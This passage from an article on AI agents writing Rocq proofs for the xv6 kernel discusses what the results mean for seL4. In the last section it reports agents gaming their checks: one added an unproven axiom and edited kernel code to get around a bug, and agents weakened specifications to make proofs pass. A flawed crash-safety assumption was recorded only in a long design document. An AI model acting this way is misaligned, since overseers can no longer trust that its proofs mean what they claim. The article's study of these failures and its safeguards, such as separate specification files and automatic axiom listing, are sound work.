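These differences do not easily account for the gap in human effort. Two people working full time for 102 days would put in a little over half a person-year. They had much better proof techniques than the seL4 team had in 2005 or 2009, and agents that could write proofs in a style too tedious for people.

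The result is also relevant to the stalled proof of seL4's SMP kernel, because it suggests that a concurrent kernel proof no longer has to take many person-years. As with CertiKOS, though, the researchers had no existing proof to preserve. The xv6 memory model also keeps each core's writes in order, so it would miss some reorderings that Arm allows.

### Finding what to prove

Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the agents effective once a function had a clear specification, but poor at devising the abstractions that make a specification clear. In the file system, the agents described everything in terms of the contents of disk blocks, which made the specifications so long and fragile that the agents could not finish the proofs. They finished them after the researchers made them define files and directories as abstract objects.

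Crash recovery caused similar trouble. xv6 writes changes to a log before applying them, so that it can complete an interrupted update after a power failure. The agents found invariants strong enough to rule out kernel crashes, but these invariants didn't connect disk blocks to files. The proof for every system call therefore had to show that replaying the log after a crash would leave a valid file system. The researchers imposed a boundary at the log. The proof below it shows that an update takes the disk from one complete state to another, so the proofs above it can ignore the individual writes.

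The researchers needed three attempts to find a workable design for crash recovery, and three each for the kernel's page tables and the safety of user programs. When an agent lacked a good plan, it could spend days adding lemmas and special cases without getting closer to the goal. The researchers would stop it, throw the work away and start again with a more precise request. They concluded that in each case they hadn't fully understood the problem. The failed attempts took them little effort, though, and showed where a specification was weak, so they sometimes asked an agent to prove a rough specification, expecting it to fail.

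Agents could also do some of the design work if they reviewed one another. One agent spent two days trying and failing to adapt the disk cache proof to a weaker memory model. Two other agents then criticised its plan in about ten rounds over a few hours, finding new problems each time. After that, the first agent completed the proofs in about two hours.

Maintenance is also difficult for AI because it involves revising old specifications more often than writing new ones. Kaashoek and Zeldovich report that agents wrote new specifications and proofs with little supervision, but needed careful prompting to revise existing ones and tended to return to the old design. Strengthening a specification for the console theorem took many iterations of about an hour each, because each attempt revealed only the next missing fact. Xu and Odersky similarly found that their agents needed help with 23% of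 the tasks that changed definitions, compared with 8% of repairs.

For seL4, this suggests that agents could already do a large part of the repair work, but a change like reply capabilities would still need someone who understands the kernel's invariants. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had worked on verified file systems for over a decade before this project, so it is unclear how far a team without that experience would have got with the same agents.

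### Accepting an agent's proof

It is unclear whether l4v's maintainers use AI agents for proof work or would accept agent-written proofs. seL4's merge rule would require Isabelle to check an agent's proof like any other, which removes much of the risk that reviewers face with AI-written code.

Reviewers would still have to check what the proof assumes and what it proves. While working on xv6's function for allocating files on disk, an agent changed the kernel code and added an axiom, an assumption that Rocq accepts without proof, to get around a bug it hadn't detected. Early in the project, agents also weakened specifications to make them easier to prove. In response, the researchers put each function's specification and proof in separate files, to make clear which file an agent should not edit while working on a proof. An automatic job lists every axiom the main theorem depends on.

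A theorem can also pass every check without proving anything useful. For a time, the crash-safety theorem assumed that the machine started with a fresh disk after every reboot, so it proved nothing about surviving a crash. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich concentrate on the main theorems and don't read the proofs. The theorem about the console depends on about 4,600 lines of their own definitions plus the RISC-V model. They have agents replace general-purpose automation with long, specialised steps because Rocq checks those faster. This makes sense if agents will make every later repair. l4v's guides recommend the opposite because people have to maintain the proofs, so an agent's proof might pass Isabelle's checks and still need rewriting before a maintainer would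 want to keep it.
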